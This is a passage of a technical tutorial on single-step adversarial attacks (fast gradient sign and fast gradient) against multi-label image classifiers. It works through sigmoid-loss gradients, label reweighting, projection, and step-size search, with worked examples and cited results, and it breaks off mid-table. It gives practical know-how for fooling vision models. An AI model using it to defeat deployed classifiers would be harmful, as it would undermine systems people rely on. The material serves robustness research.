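The minus sign before ε makes the step go down the loss, and the one before y′ turns the vector into the desired answer. If a program passes y′ instead of −y′ to the loss, the attack will push the network towards keeping "person", keeping "sheep" absent and removing "car".

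### The thresholded output has no usable gradient

Taken literally, the printed formulas don't work, because they give an input gradient of zero at almost every image. H′ contains decisions, and a decision stays constant until a score crosses the threshold. If the score for "person" falls from 0.88 to 0.87, the decision is still +1 and the loss is unchanged. The decision's derivative is therefore zero, and the chain rule multiplies the other derivatives by it. *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (2023) describes the same problem inside networks, since a threshold unit's gradient is zero except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

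When the gradient is zero, FGS takes its sign, which is also zero, and returns the original image. FG divides zero by zero, which typically gives invalid pixel values. The FGS failure is more dangerous for someone testing a network, because the program runs without an error and the network appears to resist every attack.

A working version has to compute the loss from the sigmoid scores or the logits. Song and colleagues don't state this explicitly, so it is an interpretation of their formula, but the evidence for it is strong. A sigmoid loss takes a continuous score, and their experiments produced perturbations well above zero, which a zero gradient could not produce. When Liu and colleagues restate both attacks, they compute the loss from the continuous output f(x) and apply the threshold only to decide whether the attack succeeded.

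Other attacks use the same substitution. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) attack networks that detect money laundering in payment records. They express the attacker's goal with a 0/1 loss, which counts wrong decisions, but run gradient descent on a differentiable replacement. They then convert the result back into a real set of payments before measuring the damage.

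Another remedy keeps the threshold and changes its gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) examines the straight-through estimator, which treats the threshold as the identity function during backpropagation. *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020) explains that a smooth function of similar shape, such as tanh, can supply the gradient instead. These methods are useful when the threshold is in the middle of a network. In a multi-label classifier, the threshold comes after the last layer, so the attacker can compute the loss before applying it.

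### The gradient of the sigmoid loss

The derivation is simpler if the targets are 0 and 1. Let tⱼ be 1 if label j should apply after the attack and 0 if it should not. The sigmoid loss for that label is

Lⱼ = −tⱼ ln σ(zⱼ) − (1 − tⱼ) ln(1 − σ(zⱼ))

Only one of the two terms is ever active. If the label should apply, the loss is −ln σ(zⱼ), which is small when the score is close to 1. If it should not apply, the loss is −ln(1 − σ(zⱼ)), which is small when the score is close to 0. Substituting the definition of the sigmoid gives a shorter form:

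Lⱼ = ln(1 + exp(zⱼ)) − tⱼzⱼ

The derivative of the first term with respect to zⱼ is σ(zⱼ), and the second contributes −tⱼ. The slope of the loss at the logit is therefore σ(zⱼ) − tⱼ, the score minus the target. The total loss is the sum over all the labels in A and B, so the chain rule gives the input gradient

g = Σ (σ(zⱼ) − tⱼ) ∇ₓzⱼ, summed over j in A and B

Each label adds to g the input gradient of its logit, multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. The weight is positive if the label should be off and negative if it should be on. Since the fast gradient sign and fast gradient steps both move against g, they tend to lower the logits with positive weights and raise those with negative ones.

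The size of the weight depends on how far the score is from its target. Labels in A start on the wrong side of the threshold, so their weights are at least 0.5 in absolute value, while labels in B start on the right side, so their weights are at most 0.5 in absolute value and close to zero if the network is confident. The loss therefore does little to keep a label in B on the right side if the network is confident about it at the original image, even if the step will move its logit a long way.

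Backpropagating the summed loss gives g without computing each label's gradient separately. It takes about as much computation as one backward pass, regardless of how many labels A and B contain. The attack of Tondi and colleagues uses the Jacobian, the matrix of the gradients of every output. This takes more computation but preserves information about individual labels that the sum loses.

### How this differs from softmax

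In the example, suppose the logits for person, sheep and car are 2, −1 and 3. The desired answer is "no person, sheep, car", so the targets are 0, 1 and 1. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the same logits came from a multi-class network and the target were "sheep".

| | Logit | Sigmoid score | Target | Sigmoid weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.265 |
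| sheep | −1 | 0.269 | 1 | −0.731 | −0.987 |
| car | 3 | 0.953 | 1 | −0.047 | 0.721 |

Because the softmax weights sum to zero, pushing "sheep" up also pushes the other two labels down. The larger downward push falls on "car", which the attacker wants to keep. The sigmoid weights have no fixed sum, and here they push "car" up slightly. If the attacker wanted to turn on every label at once, all the sigmoid weights would be negative, which can't happen with softmax.

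Mahmood and Elhamifar point out that removing one label from a multi-label network's output may change none, some or all of the other labels. The labels depend on the same pixels and usually on the same internal layers, even though the sigmoid loss doesn't make them compete. Raising or lowering one output may therefore change others unpredictably, as Tondi and colleagues note.

### Converting the targets and dropping set C

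Song and colleagues use −1 and +1 for the labels, while the loss above needs 0 and 1. If s is a value in the first code and t the same value in the second, then

t = (s + 1)/2 and s = 2t − 1

The desired answer −y′ = (−1, +1, +1) becomes t = (0, 1, 1). An attacker can instead keep the −1/+1 code and rewrite the loss. With s = −y′, the sigmoid loss for one label is ln(1 + exp(−sⱼzⱼ)), or ln(1 + exp(y′ⱼzⱼ)), and its gradient is the same as with t.

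Problems arise when the label encoding doesn't match the loss. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) defines the labels as −1 and +1 but prints a cross-entropy formula meant for 0 and 1, and omits the leading minus sign. Their 2024 paper uses 0 and 1 and includes the minus signs.

The vector y′ leaves out the labels in set C, but a program usually handles all the labels in a fixed order, so it has to remove the C labels from the loss in some other way. The simplest way is to multiply each label's loss by a mask value mⱼ, which is 1 for labels in A and B and 0 for labels in C. This removes the C labels from the sum, and so from the gradient.

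Setting the *target* of a C label to zero doesn't do this. In the 0 and 1 code, zero means the label should be absent, so the attack will try to remove it. In the −1 and +1 code, zero converts to a target of 0.5, which pulls the label towards the threshold.

The whole procedure is short:

```
inputs: image x, current decisions y (0 or 1), sets A and B, step size ε

for each label j:
    t[j] = 1 − y[j] if j is in A, otherwise y[j]
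    m[j] = 1 if j is in A or B, otherwise 0

z = logits of the network for x
L = sum over j of m[j] · (ln(1 + exp(z[j])) − t[j] · z[j])
g = gradient of L with respect to x, with the weights fixed

if every entry of g is 0: stop and report the failure

FGS:  r = −ε · sign(g)
FG:   r = −ε · g / (L2 norm of g)

x_new = clip(x + r)
z_new = logits of the network for x_new
success if, for every j in A or B, (z_new[j] ≥ 0) matches (t[j] = 1)
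```

Most machine-learning libraries have a built-in sigmoid loss that takes logits and avoids overflow when they are large. Passing sigmoid scores to such a function applies the sigmoid twice. The weight of each label then includes an extra factor of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is at most 0.25 and is almost zero when the label's score σ(z) is near 0 or 1.

The library can either sum or average the labels' losses, because averaging only rescales g and neither attack's step depends on the size of g. When a program processes several images together, however, FG must divide each image's gradient by that gradient's own norm. Using one norm for the whole batch would make the steps too short and unequal in length.

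### A worked example with three labels and four pixels

To finish the example, suppose that the network is linear and that its input has only four pixels. The logits have the following gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| sheep | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| car | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Multiplying each row by the sigmoid weight of its label and adding up the columns gives the input gradient:

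| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person × 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.088 |
| sheep × −0.731 | −0.146 | 0.292 | −0.073 | −0.219 |
| car × −0.047 | −0.019 | −0.009 | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Sum (g) | 0.275 | 0.547 | −0.263 | −0.126 |

Changing one pixel slightly and recomputing the loss is a quick way to check such a calculation. Raising pixel 1 by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.00275, as expected.

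For pixels 2 and 3, "person" and "sheep" agree about the direction. For pixels 1 and 4 they disagree, and the larger contribution decides. The signs of g are (+, +, −, −), so the FGS perturbation is ε(−1, −1, 1, 1). Multiplying it by each row of the first table gives the changes in the logits:

- person: (−0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1)ε = −0.9ε
- sheep: (−0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3)ε = +0.6ε
- car: (−0.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1)ε = −0.4ε

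The first two logits move in the right direction. The attacker wants to keep the label "car", but its logit falls because its weight of −0.047 is too small to influence the sign of any pixel.

Without pixel limits, "person" disappears when 2 − 0.9ε is below zero, which requires ε > 2.22. "Sheep" appears when −1 + 0.6ε reaches zero, at ε = 1.67. "Car" remains as long as 3 − 0.4ε is at least zero, which allows ε up to 7.5. The attack therefore meets all three targets only if the step size ε is between about 2.2 and 7.5.

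| ε | person | sheep | car | Total loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 3.49 | original image |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.50 | "person" still present |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.93 | success |
| 5 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.52 | success |
| 8 | −5.2 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 0.83 | "car" lost |

The total loss is lower at ε = 8 than at ε = 3, yet only the smaller step succeeds. At ε = 8, the very low losses for "person" and "sheep" offset the loss from a "car" logit just below zero. The loss gives a good direction for the step, but an attacker has to check the label decisions to find out whether the step worked.

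For FG, the L2 norm of g is 0.679, and dividing by it gives a perturbation of about ε(−0.406, −0.806, 0.388, 0.186). This changes the logits by (−0.504, +0.336, −0.226)ε. "Person" disappears at ε = 3.97, "sheep" appears at 2.97 and "car" remains until 13.3, so the attack succeeds between about 4.0 and 13.3.

With four pixels, an FGS step of 2.22 has an L2 length of 4.44, so FG reaches the target with a slightly shorter perturbation. But FG changes pixel 2 by 3.2, while FGS changes no pixel by more than 2.22.

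### What small changes to the loss do to the example

The example also shows how much the mistakes described above matter. If the program uses −1 instead of 0 as the target for "person", the weight of that label rises from 0.881 to 1.881. The signs of g stay the same, so the FGS step is still correct and testing it wouldn't reveal the mistake. The FG step, however, turns towards "person" at the expense of the other two labels, and the range in which it succeeds shrinks to between 5.2 and 10.8.

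Suppose the attacker moves "car" to set C. With a proper mask, the FGS step is again the same, but ε no longer has an upper limit because "car" doesn't have to remain in the prediction. If the program sets the target for "car" to 0 instead of masking it, the sign for pixel 3 changes. The attack then removes "person" only when ε is greater than 4, and by that point it has already removed "car".

The formulas of Song and colleagues flip the labels in A by lowering the loss for each label's new value. An attacker can also flip a label by raising the loss for its current value. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) lowers the loss for the opposite diagnosis, 1 − y, when it attacks the diagnosis of a single disease, but raises the loss for the correct labels in an untargeted attack on 15 diseases at once. The basic attack in the 2024 paper by Mahmood and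 Elhamifar also raises the loss for the labels to be flipped, with an optional second term to keep the other labels unchanged.

For a single label, the two approaches give the same FGS and FG steps, because their gradients differ only in length. With several labels, they give different steps. If a label in A has a weight of 0.881 when the attacker lowers the new loss, it has a weight of 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 when the attacker raises the old one. Raising the old loss therefore puts the least weight on the labels that are furthest from flipping. A label's weight also keeps growing after it flips, so an iterative attack can put much of its weight on labels that have already flipped.

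In the example, raising the old loss reduces the weight of "person" to 0.119 and "sheep" to −0.269, while "car" keeps its weight of −0.047. Pixel 1 now has a negative slope, and FGS changes the logits by (+0.1, +1.0, +0.4)ε. The logit for "person" rises, so FGS cannot remove the label at any step size. FG still works, but ε must be at least 8.1, about twice as large as before.

Even with the right loss, there may be no step size at which the attack succeeds. If "car" had started with a logit of 0.8 instead of 3 and the direction of the FGS step had stayed the same, "car" would have disappeared at ε = 2, before "person" did. Mahmood and Elhamifar show a similar conflict on a real photograph, in an attack on the label "bicycle". The related labels "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" remain until ε reaches 0.2, but the decision on "person" changes once ε exceeds 0.125. No step size therefore removes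 all three vehicle labels without also changing the decision on "person".

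## Balancing labels that pull the step in different directions

When no step size meets all the targets, the attacker can still change the step's direction by reweighting the labels. The sigmoid loss gives each label the weight σ(z) − t, which is set only by the label's score z and target t. The weight doesn't depend on whether a step of size ε can flip the label, or on how many other labels pull the step in the same direction.

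### Weights that stay fixed for the whole step

If an attacker wants to switch off three labels with logits of 6, 3 and 0.5, the labels get weights of 0.998, 0.953 and 0.622, so the label nearest to flipping gets the least weight.

For a label in set B, the weight grows only if the label moves towards the threshold. An absent label with a logit of −3 has a weight of 0.047. At a logit of −0.5 the weight would be 0.378, and at 1, on the wrong side of the threshold, it would be 0.731. An iterative attack recomputes the weights after each small step, so it resists the change more strongly as the label drifts, whereas a single-step attack uses 0.047 throughout. In the three-label example, "car" also started with a weight of 0.047. By the time FGS had removed "car", at ε = 8, its weight would have been 0.55.

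### A count for 80 labels

Many small weights can still outweigh a large one. Suppose a network has 80 labels and a photograph shows only a person and a dog. The attacker wants to remove "person", which has a logit of 3, and doesn't care about "dog". The other 78 labels, all with a logit of −3, should stay absent. "Person" has a weight of 0.953, while those 78 labels have weights of 0.047 each, or about 3.7 in total.

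How much this matters depends on the directions of the gradients. If every logit's input gradient has length 1, the weighted sum of the 78 held labels' gradients has length 0.42 when they are all perpendicular to each other. When they all point the same way, the sum has length 3.7, almost four times the pull of "person".

All 79 weights are positive, so the step is meant to lower all 79 logits. These goals conflict only if lowering "person" raises the others. For an FG step, the predicted change in the "person" logit is proportional to −(0.953 + 3.7c), where c is the average cosine of the angle between the "person" gradient and the gradients of the held labels. If c is below about −0.26, the step is predicted to make "person" more likely.

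Labels the attacker wants to keep present have negative weights, so keeping one label conflicts with removing another when their gradients point the same way. This usually happens with related labels such as "bicycle" and "wheeled vehicle".

The network's confidence matters too. If the held labels had logits of −6, their combined weight would be only 0.19, but in a network with 9,600 labels, the same logits would give a combined weight of about 24. If an attacker simply sums the losses, the balance therefore depends on the number of labels and the network's confidence.

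### Too many targets for a small step

Spreading a step across many labels can also fail when no labels have to stay unchanged. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Van Thiel looked for attacks that flip as many labels as possible within an L∞ limit. The experiments used MI-FGSM, which repeats small FGS steps and lets earlier gradients influence later ones. Its first gradient is the one FGS would use with the same weights, but MI-FGSM can correct its direction in later steps, so the results are only indirect evidence about a single step.

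Van Thiel points out that the sigmoid loss is almost a straight line in the logit for labels far from their targets. These labels get nearly the same weight, so the attack spreads its budget over them. One example is an attack on Query2Label, a transformer trained on the 80 labels of the photograph collection MS-COCO. With ε = 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale, the attack raised most scores considerably, but 14 labels ended between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of flipping.

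For example, suppose a linear network has two input values and two labels, each with a logit of −3, and the logits' gradients are (3, −2) and (−2, 3). The attacker wants to switch both labels on. The labels have equal weights, so an FGS step with ε = 1 is (1, 1), which raises each logit by 1 and flips neither label. A step aimed at the first label alone is (1, −1), which raises its logit from −3 to 2.

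To find out how many labels to target, van Thiel varied the number of labels targeted, choosing those closest to the threshold and masking the rest. In tests of two networks on two datasets, the highest number of flips was about 0.6 times the number of targeted labels. An attacker who expects to flip 12 labels should therefore target about 20.

Some targeted labels don't flip because the score imperfectly predicts how easily a label flips. Van Thiel also attacked each label separately on 100 images and compared the attack's success rate with the label's original score. For labels to be switched on, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.76 in three of the four cases, but absent in the fourth, a network trained with asymmetric loss (ASL) on the NUS-WIDE collection. Other labels don't flip because their gradients point in different directions, as in the two-label example.

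### Shifting weight towards the threshold

An attacker can use a loss that gives distant labels less weight instead of masking them. Van Thiel's linear loss is the sigmoid score for a label the attacker wants to switch off, and 1 minus the score for a label the attacker wants to switch on. The printed formula has the score minus 1 in the second case, which would push the label the wrong way. The weight at the logit has magnitude σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at the threshold.

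Song and colleagues use another weighting in ML-CW, their multi-label version of an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner. The hinge loss for each label is zero if the label already meets its target, and otherwise grows in proportion to the distance between the label's score and the threshold.

| Position of the logit | Sigmoid loss | Linear loss | Hinge loss on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units on the wrong side | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
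| 3 units on the wrong side | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 units on the wrong side | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 units on the right side | 0.378 | 0.235 | 0 |
| 3 units on the right side | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 6 units on the right side | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |

The linear loss is a poor choice for an attack with many held labels, because it gives the same weight to a label 3 units on the wrong side as to one 3 units on the right side. In the 80-label count, the weight of "person" falls from 0.953 to 0.045, while the combined weight of the held labels is still about 3.5, which is now 78 times that of "person" instead of about four times. Van Thiel's attacks held no labels, so they did not have this problem.

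With the hinge loss, every held label starts with a weight of zero, so set B has no effect on a single step. The penalty in Mahmood and Elhamifar's 2025 paper also starts at zero and stays there until a held logit changes sign. Neither can protect a label in an attack that computes its gradient only at the original image.

In van Thiel's tests on MS-COCO with an ASL network, the linear loss worked better than the sigmoid loss at small ε and worse at large ε. The thesis proposes two methods for adapting to the budget:

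- SLAM mixes the two losses. The sigmoid loss gets a larger share when an estimate suggests that ε is large enough to flip many labels.
- CLASS keeps the sigmoid loss but targets only a subset, about 1.66 times as many labels as it expects to flip. It chooses them by score and, optionally, by how strongly they move together under attack.

The gains over ordinary MI-FGSM reached 61% for SLAM and 131% for CLASS. The table gives the average number of flipped labels, out of 80, for the ASL network on MS-COCO. The last CLASS entry matches the one for the sigmoid loss because the subset had grown to include every label.

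| ε (0 to 1 scale) | Sigmoid loss, all labels | SLAM | CLASS, by score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.003 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| 0.006 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| 0.012 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 70.5 |

The 131% gain comes from the first row, where ε is about a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. A change that small is lost when the image is saved in whole levels. The gains are 28% and 53% in the second row and have disappeared by the last row.

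CLASS also depends on the score being a good guide. It wasn't on NUS-WIDE with the ASL network, where CLASS flipped 22.3 labels at ε = 0.014, compared with 28.3 for the ordinary attack. Van Thiel repeated one experiment on Query2Label with L2-limited steps, the iterative counterpart of FG. At the smallest budget, SLAM gained 27% and CLASS 7%.

Both methods need preparation for each network. Estimating how many labels will flip took about 300 gradient computations for Query2Label on MS-COCO. Measuring how the labels move together took about 20,000 for the ASL network on the same dataset, according to van Thiel's formula. An attacker can reuse these results on many images, but for a single image the preparation takes far more computation than the one gradient that FGS needs.

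### Targets and held labels in conflict

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) studied attacks that add a loss for the target labels to a loss for all the others. On OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels, the gradients of the two losses usually pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8 or lower for most images.

The network may have learned correlations between labels, so that an attack on one label also moves the other. Van Thiel's measurements support this explanation. When an attack raised the score of one label, the scores of labels that often appear with it in the training photographs tended to rise too. The pattern was similar on photographs from a different dataset, which suggests that it comes from the network rather than the particular images.

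To measure the damage, Mahmood and Elhamifar compared three versions of their iterative attack on OpenImages with ε = 0.05. One version ignored the held labels, one added the two losses, and one used a projection that, to a first approximation, keeps the step from changing the held labels' total loss. All three chose their target sets the same way. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of images on which every target flipped, and the last three give the percentage of held labels that changed in those successful attacks.

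| Labels chosen | Success: ignored | Success: added | Success: projected | Changed: ignored | Changed: added | Changed: projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 91.4 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 52.7 | 99.0 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 100 | 22.5 | 99.0 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 98.1 | 10.1 | 96.5 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Adding the losses protects the held labels largely by preventing the attack from working. Projection mostly avoids this problem. But an attack counts as successful here if the targets flip, regardless of the other labels, and 0.06% of 9,600 labels is about six. If an attacker put all the other labels in set B, an attack that changed six of them would fail under Song and colleagues' definition.

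The choice of loss may explain part of the collapse in the "added" column. These attacks raise the loss for a target's present value, so a target that the network predicts confidently starts with as little weight as each held label. Lowering the loss for the new value would balance them better at the start, but with a single target, its gradient would conflict just as much with that of the held labels.

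### Masking, reweighting, normalising and projecting

An attacker who computes the target gradient and the held gradient separately can combine them in any proportion. Let u_A and u_B be the two gradients, each divided by its L2 norm, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. An FG step then moves against

u_A + λu_B

where λ sets how much the held labels count. Setting λ = 0 masks them. Setting λ = 1 normalises the two gradients before adding them, so that neither dominates because of its length. If the gradients conflict, λ = −c projects the target gradient, leaving only the part perpendicular to the held one. The table shows the predicted effects for c = −0.8. A value of −1 is the full reduction that a step of the same length could achieve if it served that loss alone.

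| λ | Method | Change in target loss | Change in held loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mask the held labels | −1.00 | +0.80 |
| 0.5 | reweight by hand | −0.89 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | project | −0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | normalise and add | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 2 | plain sum, if the held gradient is twice as long | +0.45 | −0.89 |

Masking needs only one gradient computation and gives the strongest step towards the targets, but it does not protect the other labels. It is the natural choice for labels that really belong in set C. It is risky for labels in set B, even if the network is confident about them, because their gradients can still be steep.

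The other methods need two gradient computations, one for each loss. After that, trying another λ takes only a forward pass to check the labels. The main difficulty with reweighting is finding a good value, and there may not be one that meets every target. When Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025) doubled the weight of the penalty for held labels from 15 to 30, using universal perturbations on NUS-WIDE, the percentage of held labels that changed fell from 6.5% to 4.4%, but the success rate also fell, from 99.1% to 93.1%.

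That paper also tested computing one perturbation per label in advance and adding up the ones needed. On OpenImages, this succeeded on 97.6% of images for one label, 29.6% for two and 0.4% for five. Perturbations optimised for all five labels together succeeded on 95.7%. These were universal perturbations, so the numbers don't apply to FGS, but steps computed separately for each label can cancel each other in the same way.

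Normalising guarantees that an FG step does not raise either loss, to a first approximation. When the gradients are nearly opposite, though, most of each cancels and the step does little for the targets. Projection does more for the targets because it only keeps the held loss constant. Mahmood and Elhamifar use both methods in their 2024 attack. On OpenImages they project when the cosine is −0.85 or lower, and otherwise normalise and add. (Their printed definition of the target gradient omits the minus sign that it has in the attack's objective. Taken literally, a negative cosine would mean that the two aims agree, so a program has to restore the sign before making this choice.)

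Projection needs more care with FGS. Mahmood and Elhamifar first take the sign of the target gradient, then project the resulting vector, and finally rescale it so that its largest entry is ε. In the example with three labels and four pixels, the FGS direction (−1, −1, 1, 1) lowers the logit of "car" by 0.4ε. Removing the part that lies along the gradient of "car" and rescaling gives roughly (−0.33, −0.52, 1, 0.62). The logits then change as follows:

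- person: −0.46ε
- sheep: +0.43ε
- car: 0

Ignoring pixel limits, the attack now succeeds at any ε above about 4.3. This is true even if "car" starts at a logit of 0.8, where no step size worked for ordinary FGS. However, the required ε is almost twice the 2.2 that FGS needed to remove "person". The result is also no longer a true FGS step, because most pixels change by less than ε.

The order of the operations matters. If a program projects the gradient first and then takes the sign, the direction in this example is again (−1, −1, 1, 1), so the projection has no effect.

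When several labels are held, projection keeps only their *total* loss constant, so one label can move towards the threshold while others move away from it. Labels with very small weights barely affect the total, so they get almost no protection. An attacker could project out each held label's gradient separately, but that takes one gradient computation per label and leaves less of the target gradient each time. Even then, the protection is exact only for a linear network. Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack recomputes the projection at every iteration, which a single-step attack cannot do.

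### Moving related labels into the target set

Some conflicts disappear if the attacker changes the target. Suppose an attack removes "bicycle" and holds "vehicle", and both have a logit of 3. The weight of "vehicle" is −0.047, which pulls its logit up. If the attacker moves "vehicle" from set B to set A, its weight becomes 0.953. Its gradient then helps remove "bicycle", provided the two labels' gradients point the same way.

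Mahmood and Elhamifar do this with consistent target sets for labels connected by a hierarchy. In their 2022 paper, they tested such sets against a detector that looks for contradictions, such as "vehicle" without any particular kind of vehicle. They used an iterative attack with ε = 0.004 to remove one label at a time from the output of ML-GCN, a network that explicitly learns relationships between labels. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that the detector caught.

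| Labels to flip | Other labels | PASCAL VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen label only | ignored | 71.9 | 95.2 |
| chosen label only | held | 94.9 | 84.2 |
| consistent set | ignored | 45.0 | 84.3 |
| consistent set | held | 0 | 0 |

In every row, at least 97% of the attacks flipped their targets, so the success rate alone would not show these differences. On PASCAL VOC, holding all the other labels fixed made detection more likely because it kept the parents of the removed label in place. The zeros in the last row apply only to this detector, which used the same hierarchy as the attack.

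A larger target set also makes the attack harder, because the step must move more logits across the threshold. An attacker who needs to keep the "vehicle" label can't move it to set A.

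## Choosing the step size and clipping to valid pixels

After the attacker chooses a target, a loss and a balance between the labels, the gradient gives the direction of the step, and the attacker only has to choose its length ε. An iterative attack has one limit for each small step and another for the total change. FGS and FG make the whole change in one step, so ε determines both how visible the perturbation is and how far the attack extrapolates from a gradient that is exact only at the original image.

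If ε is too small, the logits move in the right direction but no label crosses its threshold. If ε is too large, the step can also push a held label across its threshold. In the example with three labels and four pixels, FGS met every target only when ε was between about 2.2 and 7.5, and above that range it removed "car". That network was linear. In a deep network, a long step can also fail because the slopes change along the way.

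With one extra forward pass, the attacker can roughly locate the useful range by taking a tiny step, measuring how far each logit moves, and extrapolating. In the example, an FGS step of 0.1 changes the logits from (2, −1, 3) to (1.91, −0.94, 2.96), and extrapolating gives the same range as before. For a deep network, the result is only an estimate. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) made a similar prediction for every MNIST test image and compared it with the smallest ε that actually caused a misclassification. The predicted and actual values agreed best on images that needed only a small step.

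### Equal values of ε are not equal budgets

FGS measures ε in the L∞ norm and FG measures it in the L2 norm. For an image with n values, and before any clipping, the sizes are:

| | L∞ norm | RMSD | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | ε | ε | ε√n |
| FG | between ε/√n and ε | ε/√n | ε |

(The FGS row assumes that no slope is exactly zero.)

Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 268,203 values, and √n is about 518. The same ε therefore gives an FGS perturbation 518 times as long as the FG one:

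| Step on the 0 to 255 scale | The same ε on the 0 to 1 scale | RMSD in levels | L2 norm in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS, ε = 8 | 0.031 | 8 | 4,143 |
| FG, ε = 8 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 8 |
| FG, ε = 4,143 | 16.2 | 8 | 4,143 |

To match the two methods by L2 norm or RMSD, the attacker sets the FG ε to √n times the FGS ε. To match them by L∞ norm, the attacker shortens the FG step until its largest single change equals the FGS ε. Matching by L2 norm or RMSD favours FG, while matching by L∞ norm favours FGS, as the comparison of the two steps showed. It is therefore fairer to report more than one norm.

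Converting from the 0 to 1 scale to levels is simpler, because it multiplies all three measures by 255. But assuming the wrong scale still changes the step size. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.007 on the panda image, which is one level on GoogLeNet's input scale but would be 1.8 levels on the 0 to 1 scale.

L2 norms are especially easy to misread. Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 attack reached random target classes on Inception v3 with an average L2 norm of 0.96 on the 0 to 1 scale. Spread over 268,203 values, that is an RMSD of about half an 8-bit pixel level, although 0.96 looks like almost the full range.

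Papers don't always make the unit of the step size clear. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues use ε for both "fast grad. L2" and the sign methods, and they specify it in pixel values from 0 to 255. If they drew ε from the same range for both, up to 16, the L2 images they trained on had an RMSD of at most 0.03 and were practically unperturbed. That might explain why the network trained on those images classified only 22.5% of "step l.l." images correctly at ε = 16, while an ordinary network in the same paper, trained for longer, classified 29.5% correctly. Song and colleagues also give a single range, 0 to 10, for FGS and FG, but the RMSD they report for FG is hundreds of times what an L2 step of 10 levels could produce on a 299 by 299 image.

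### Searching for the smallest step that works

Since one gradient serves every step size, searching for a working ε adds only forward passes. For FGS on an ordinary 8-bit image, the search is short:

```
g = gradient of the loss at x              (one backward pass)

for ε = 1, 2, 3, ... up to the largest change allowed:
    x_new = clip(x − ε · sign(g))
    run the network on x_new               (one forward pass)
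    if every label in A and B is right:
        return x_new and ε

report failure
```

Whole-number step sizes are enough for FGS because the stored image contains only whole levels, so a step of 2.4 rounds to the same image as a step of 2. With a limit of 16 levels, 16 forward passes cover every image that FGS can produce, and the attacker can run them as one batch. In the three-label example, the attack first succeeds at ε = 3. FG needs a finer grid of step sizes because its changes differ in size across pixels and round at different step lengths.

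Bisection, which repeatedly halves the range, looks faster but can fail because it assumes that if one step size works, all larger ones do too. In the example, FGS fails at ε = 8, so bisection would try larger steps, although only smaller ones work. Bisection is safe only between an ε that fails and a larger one that succeeds. It will then find a point where failure changes to success, but it may miss a smaller ε that works, as may a coarse grid.

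The search also needs an upper limit. When Carlini and Wagner tested targeted FGS, they searched over ε for each image and counted a success "no matter how much change was required". They reported the average distance alongside the success rate, but they averaged only over the successes. On MNIST with random targets, the average was 0.26 on the 0 to 1 scale, for the 42% of images where any ε worked. Such an average can fall when an attack gets worse, if the attack starts failing on the images that needed the largest steps.

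The smallest successful step isn't always the best, because it leaves at least one label close to its threshold, where a small disturbance may undo the attack. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. For untargeted FGS, the share of successful images that were classified correctly after being photographed fell steadily as ε grew, from 61.1% at ε = 2 to 46.7% at ε = 4, 33.3% at ε = 8 and 12.5% at ε = 16. Each experiment used only 102 images.

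A larger step also helps an attacker who computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another. When *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* raised ε from 8 to 16 for several attacks, the number of images that fooled the first network rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second rose by more than 20%. An attacker who expects either kind of disturbance might choose an ε in the middle of the successful range, or the largest ε that people won't notice.

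### One step size for each image or one for all

Searching for the smallest ε that changes the classifier's answer on each image measures something different from testing at one fixed ε. Xu and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an image as the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer, and adversarial loss as the highest loss that any perturbation within a fixed ε can cause. A better attack might find a smaller perturbation or cause a higher loss, so a search with FGS gives an upper bound on the norm of the smallest perturbation, and a test at fixed ε gives a lower bound on the adversarial loss.

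With an attack that always found the best perturbation, the two tests would agree on how many images fail within a given budget. They need not agree for a single step, as a longer step can fail where a shorter one succeeded. Suppose that FGS works on three images in these ranges:

| | Works for ε between |
|---|---|
| First image | 1 and 3 |
| Second image | 2 and 5 |
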